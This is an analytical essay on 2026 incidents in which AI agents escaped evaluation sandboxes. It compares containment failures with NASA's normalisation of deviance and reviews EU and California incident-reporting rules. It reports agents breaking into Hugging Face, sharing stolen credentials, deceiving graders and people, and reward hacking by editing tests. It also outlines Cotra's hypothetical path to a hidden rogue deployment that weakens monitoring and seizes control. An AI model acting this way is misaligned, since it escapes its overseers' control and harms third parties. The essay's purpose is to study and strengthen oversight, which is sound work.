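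Both measures can make a test less informative. Testers want some tasks that no model has solved yet, because those show when a new model has become more capable. If OpenAI removed all 198 unsolved tasks from ExploitGym, it would probably lose some that are possible but very hard. An agent with an easy way to stop may give up on a task it could have completed, so its score would understate its ability. Testers can avoid the first problem by having a reference solution for each task, but experts may need hours to write one for a difficult exploit.

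Stating limits is the easiest remedy, and in Siren it made a large difference. It works less well for some models. Even with the rules in place, Mythos 5 reached outside far more often than the newest models did. Limits may also lower a capability score if they make the model too cautious to use legitimate methods. McKerchar sensibly advises operators to rely wherever they can on deterministic controls, which work the same way whatever the model decides, and to treat prompts and safety training as additional layers of defence.

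Blocked outbound access and virtual machines should come first, because they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Monitoring, solvable tasks and stated limits are more useful as additions to these controls than as substitutes, partly because they fail for different reasons. For example, an unknown flaw in a hypervisor wouldn't make a task unsolvable. OpenAI also calls for independent, overlapping controls across prevention, detection and response. But no company has published a test of the full combination against agents searching for new flaws, so its failure rate hasn't been measured.

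### How much depends on the models' limits

A sandbox may also hold because the agent inside lacks the skill to escape. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on limited skill in its broader argument about misalignment, which begins with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report concludes that the risk is low, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that its threat models concern catastrophic risks. A low rating is therefore compatible with the summer's break-ins, which were serious for their victims but far from catastrophic.

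Jurkovic and colleagues agreed in October that the risk was low, but thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

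The review was relatively brief, and Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review. The veto is a weaker reason for doubt because the verdict was not flattering.

If the risk is low only because models have limited capability, that protection can disappear even if the sandbox stays the same. Scores on SandboxEscapeBench rose sharply within months, although a larger token limit accounts for part of the gain. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its own analysis, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

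A developer may also find it hard to tell when a model has passed an important threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, again found that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The same uncertainty applies to a sandbox that has only held weaker models, even though that threshold doesn't measure the ability to escape. Operators therefore need to test the sandbox again whenever they put a stronger model inside.

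## Does treating escapes as routine reduce the risk or hide it?

An operator whose sandbox has held through thousands of runs can easily stop worrying about it, even after switching to stronger models, for which that record is less relevant. Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because earlier ones caused no disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board.

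### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Challenger was lost because rubber O-ring seals failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had known for years that O-rings were coming back from flights damaged. According to Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, the critical decision came when engineers first found damage they hadn't expected and judged it acceptable because a second O-ring would back up the first. That judgment became a precedent for later flights.

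Vaughan's 1996 book on the Challenger disaster divides the process into five steps: a sign of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. Each safe return made it easier to accept the risk again. The engineers compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted, not with their original expectation of none, so the amount they accepted grew a lot through a series of small increases.

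The warnings were also less clear at the time than they look now. Some were mixed, because several undamaged flights would follow a damaged one and convince the engineers they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, such as the one in January 1985, when the worst damage before the disaster came after three very cold nights. The engineers had no proof that cold was the cause and thought such weather unlikely to return. By the middle of that year, O-rings were eroding on every flight, and the engineers took this as a sign that they understood the joint.

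The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their data, which were incomplete and inconsistent, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. The same engineers had recommended flying before, despite the damage. Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed every launch rule and concluded that the disaster was a "mistake, not misconduct". The agency had a written procedure for deciding which risks to accept.

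NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and engineers had come to accept that too. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about both problems and their histories. But senior officials and safety staff relied on the project teams for evidence, so they saw each problem as the teams had defined it. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything.

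### Rehberger's warning about AI

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He uses the term for a "gradual and systemic over-reliance" on language model output, especially in agents. He regards a model as an untrusted part of any system, so the security checks have to be outside it. If a company lets a model act unchecked and nothing goes wrong, the checks begin to seem unnecessary. In a post about the essay, Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm.

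The comparison fits coding assistants well. Users who click "Trust" on every project have usually come to no harm, and each safe project makes the next click easier. But the comparison has limits, because NASA began with a clear standard that the O-rings should not be damaged. A company that never decided what its agents may do had a low standard from the start, so its problem isn't drift. NASA's engineers also inspected the boosters after flights, whereas a company that reads only a sample of its transcripts may never see the damage.

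"Normalising" escapes can mean routinely reporting every failure, including harmless ones, or it can mean coming to accept the failures. NASA did both. Its engineers documented the O-ring damage on the space shuttle and discussed it in formal reviews, then approved the next flight. A complete record therefore offers little protection unless a report obliges someone to act.

A similar concern applies to Anthropic, whose safety reports had by April 2026 included the rate at which Mythos Preview got around network restrictions during training. Three months later, the company discovered that its cybersecurity tests had been online all along. The two problems were different, but Anthropic knew its models looked for routes to the internet and so had good reason to check those routes. Publishing the rate did not lead it to do so in time.

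### The case for routine reporting

The best-known argument for routine reporting comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

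The US government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. If a person reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator normally imposes no penalty, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Flying has become far safer since then, but reporting is only part of the reason. After the same crash, for example, the regulator also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

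Many software companies hold blameless reviews after a failure, because staff who expect punishment tend to leave things out. Reviewers ask what the people on duty knew and why their decisions made sense to them. OpenAI's published account of 27 June, when its on-call staff let a flagged evaluation continue, lacks this kind of detail, so other companies can't tell whether their own staff would make the same mistake.

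OpenAI's admission in July 2026 prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own break-ins. This is good evidence that one AI company's disclosure can help another, but weaker evidence for routine, voluntary reporting. OpenAI's announcement was major news about a serious attack, which Hugging Face had already made public. Anthropic may have acted because it feared an embarrassing discovery rather than out of a habit of learning from others.

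In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written email-copying scripts but never run them. The incident affected no outsider, and it is the kind of near miss that the aviation system collects. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post, therefore goes too far in claiming that OpenAI discloses things only when outsiders force it to. The post also claims that the public might never have heard of the attack if Hugging Face had kept quiet, but nobody can know what OpenAI would have done in that case.

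Disclosing an incident can bring praise or penalties. Schneier, who had described the British case as an AI "going rogue", later said in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that AISI was a good group and had drawn good lessons. But the two companies that published the most about their incidents now face possible investigations in Europe. A company that expects fines for what it reveals may reveal less, which is why the aviation system separates honest mistakes from offences.

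### The case that familiarity hides risk

OpenAI's decision of 27 June looks much like one round of Vaughan's cycle, with a warning, a review and permission to carry on. NASA's engineers had also gained confidence from repairing the booster joints. OpenAI resumed testing after repairing the package proxy, but agents got back onto the internet within two days.

Testing agents by having them attack software also makes alarming activity look normal. An alert about a network scan would worry most companies, but responders who trace it to a hacking exercise already have an innocent explanation. Similarly, NASA's engineers found something wrong with every returning shuttle, so a new fault did not stand out.

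However, hindsight is one of several other explanations. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response, and Vaughan likewise warns that signs that confused insiders look like clear warnings to outsiders who know the outcome. In June no agent had yet broken into Hugging Face's servers, and companies deal with many alerts that lead to nothing.

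Hindsight is only part of the explanation, because the responders already knew that agents in supposedly separate sandboxes were exchanging messages and using the proxy to reach other systems. They could have recognised that a boundary had failed without foreseeing the later attack. The June alert was genuine, so OpenAI's new rule on pausing work after severe alerts would probably have applied if the company had classed the alert as severe.

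Poor communication is another possible explanation. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know how much it mattered. This resembles structural secrecy, which contributed to NASA's disasters. It differs from getting used to danger, because the leaders could not have grown used to something they didn't know about. Responsibility also seems to have been unclear. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of a safety or security incident, and it is now specifying which teams must respond and who can stop an experiment.

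Vaughan's NASA cases unfolded over years of repeated decisions, while OpenAI's published timeline covers about three months. OpenAI has not said whether its on-call staff had let similar alerts pass before, so the decision is consistent with normalisation of deviance but doesn't prove it. A log of earlier alerts from the same tests, with the reasons for dismissing each one, would help show whether it occurred.

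The British case is a clearer example of a judgment that nobody had updated. AISI had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk with weaker models and kept the arrangement as the models improved. It also described its choices as common practice in the field, which can make a risk feel approved. But the comparison with NASA is imperfect here too, because NASA kept flying as the damage mounted, whereas AISI had never before seen an agent try to deceive real people. AISI seems to have overlooked a change in the models rather than a series of warnings. The comparison will become stronger if AISI's audit of past evaluations finds earlier signs that staff saw and dismissed.

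Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, makes a related criticism of OpenAI in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). He argues that the company relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as it goes on. He recommends a fresh assessment each time an agent gains a new ability. This would be demanding for runs that last several days, but the principle is easy to apply to a change of model, which happens less often and which the operator always knows about.

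### How significant were the incidents?

Commentators disagree more about what to compare the OpenAI case with than about what happened. Some compare it with other break-ins and find it fairly ordinary. Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, cites the writer Martin Alderson's point that Hugging Face is unusually easy to attack because its services run models and code from strangers. Hugging Face also called the weaknesses familiar. These points help explain how the agents got in, but not why hundreds of them tried.

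Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) questions the more dramatic interpretation of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had called the agents a "civilization" and given some of them nicknames from ancient history. Semafor points out that language models use English because of how companies build them, so their messages can look eerily like human conversation. That is a good reason not to read human feelings into the messages, but it has less bearing on the danger, because the agents divided up work and shared stolen credentials.

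Others see a turning point. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called the incident the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) agrees that the agents had "gone rogue" but notes that they never copied their own weights out of OpenAI, so they still ran on the company's computers and OpenAI could shut them down. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk.

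Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more alarmed. At a conference in November 2026, he said, "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," according to Hindustan Times. He was referring mainly to the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and he warned that something similar could happen in financial markets. He said the agents broke into Hugging Face and then "came back" to take over a large part of OpenAI. In OpenAI's timeline, however, the two attacks overlapped, and the company reported no effect on its products or customer data.

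Whether "loss of control" is the right term depends on the definition. A United Nations scientific panel uses it to mean that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, but it stopped them once it understood what they were doing. Russell's description is therefore fair if failing to constrain the agents counts as losing control, but too strong if it implies that OpenAI could not have regained control.

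#### What Cotra meant by halfway to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was not giving a probability of takeover or predicting that AI would soon take over the world. She added an explanation on 30 August, after readers asked what she meant.

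She placed the Hugging Face attack on a scale from the typical reward hack of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or looked up an answer, to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She thought the attack was more than halfway to a takeover in what the agents were inclined to do. She based this on the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their aims were, and how deceptive they were.

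Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running inside a company without its knowledge. She expects models will probably be capable of this within six months, but did not apply that timeline to a takeover. In her scenario, the hidden agents would recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more work to AI, the agents could gain control of the company and the models it built next. If governments and armies depended on those models by then, the agents might be able to seize power.

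Cotra's surprise is informative because she knew the field well, and the incident was still more serious than she had expected in all five ways she lists. But the Hugging Face attack is evidence only about the start of her scenario. She acknowledges that the agents were hardly trying to hide from people or plan for the long term, and there is no agreed way to measure how far an incident is from a takeover. One commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and found communication and concealment useful. The agents' methods would be no safer if that were true, though their motives would be less sinister.

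On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra said the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". She worries that future agents could be better at covering their tracks. If she is right, a year with few reported incidents after the summer of 2026 might mean that containment had improved or that agents had become harder to catch. People could also start to judge new incidents against the Hugging Face attack. A break-in at one small company would then look minor, although it would have been extraordinary a year before.

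### Who has to report an incident

Companies in the European Union and California must report some incidents by law, but neither set of rules clearly covers all the cases from 2026. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

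A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for this duty. Companies that sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning about it, and some other kinds of harm within two to 15 days. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and announced it the next day, so it would have met a five-day deadline. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and published them on 30 July. It may also have met the deadline, but the officials did not say when it told the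 Commission.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As passed, it gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. They have only 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four types of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
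- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody died or was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth type of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, might apply. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so OpenAI probably can't rely on that exclusion. Lawyers could still argue about whether fooling an automated grader counts as deceiving the developer, and whether the incident showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

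California's law covers models that a company uses only internally, but it requires reports of most incidents only if they cause severe harm. The European code covers cyberattacks that cause much less harm, but it may not apply to a model that was never on the market. Both place their duties on developers. AISI and Trajectory Labs were testing other organisations' models, so neither clearly required them to report.

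#### The dispute over research

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules might therefore not cover the research model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI never planned to release that model. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, so it doesn't easily describe an attack that nobody intended.

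In October, a Commission official gave reporters a different interpretation. Under this reading, the rules do not apply during testing, but they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes sense for victims, since an attack does the same damage whether or not the model is for sale. But if the duties begin only when containment fails, they can't require a company to build a secure sandbox beforehand. Punto Informatico expects the broad interpretation to lead to legal disputes.

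OpenAI's case is also mixed, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, was already available to customers. OpenAI could reply that it was testing the model without the public version's safeguards.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources suggested that the Commission could also get around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would cover the sandbox itself, which the official's October interpretation would not. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It has also asked whether the break-ins affected organisations based in the EU.

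Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. But the two companies have another possible defence, because the Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August, after the break-ins they disclosed in July. The Commission must also consider relations with Washington, as President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

### Signs of learning and signs of complacency

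A company's response to alerts is a better guide to whether it is learning than its incident count, which depends on how hard it searches. OpenAI could publish how many severe alerts it received, how many led to a pause and who allowed work to resume. If many alerts led to very few pauses, staff might be explaining the alerts away. Their reasons for continuing would show whether they judged each alert against the original boundary or against what they had previously allowed.

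AISI staff must now justify internet access for each cybersecurity test, and OpenAI allows some research tasks to use its cached web service case by case. NASA's engineers also wrote a justification before each flight, so requiring one is not enough. Rules for exceptions work if reviewers refuse some requests. If every request is approved and the justifications begin to look alike, exceptions have become routine.

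Anthropic revised its first explanation of its incidents, and this willingness to reopen old conclusions is a good sign. By contrast, OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario". Vaughan observed that investigations often end by convincing the public that a disaster was an anomaly, while many of its causes remain. OpenAI did change a great deal after the attack, so the label alone isn't enough to conclude that the company is complacent. A second escape through another shared service would be much stronger evidence of complacency, because it would mean that OpenAI had repaired one program but left the design weakness in place.

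It also matters whether the people who check the repairs are independent. After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with authority over the whole agency. NASA set one up, but at its individual centres, programmes still funded the safety staff who were supposed to oversee them. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board said it had "no confidence" that other repairs would make the shuttle safer without changes in management. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's own safety advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the company's plans. Outside reviewers who can choose which records to see and publish what they find would be a stronger check.

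Some of NASA's improvements after Challenger worked at first. According to Vaughan, budget cuts later reduced the safety staff again, and a run of successful flights made the cuts seem reasonable. She also cautions that after a second disaster, people tend to forget the mistakes that the changes had prevented. AI companies will face a similar test after a long period without a public incident, when staff have to decide whether to keep using closed networks and pausing runs even though these measures still slow down research.
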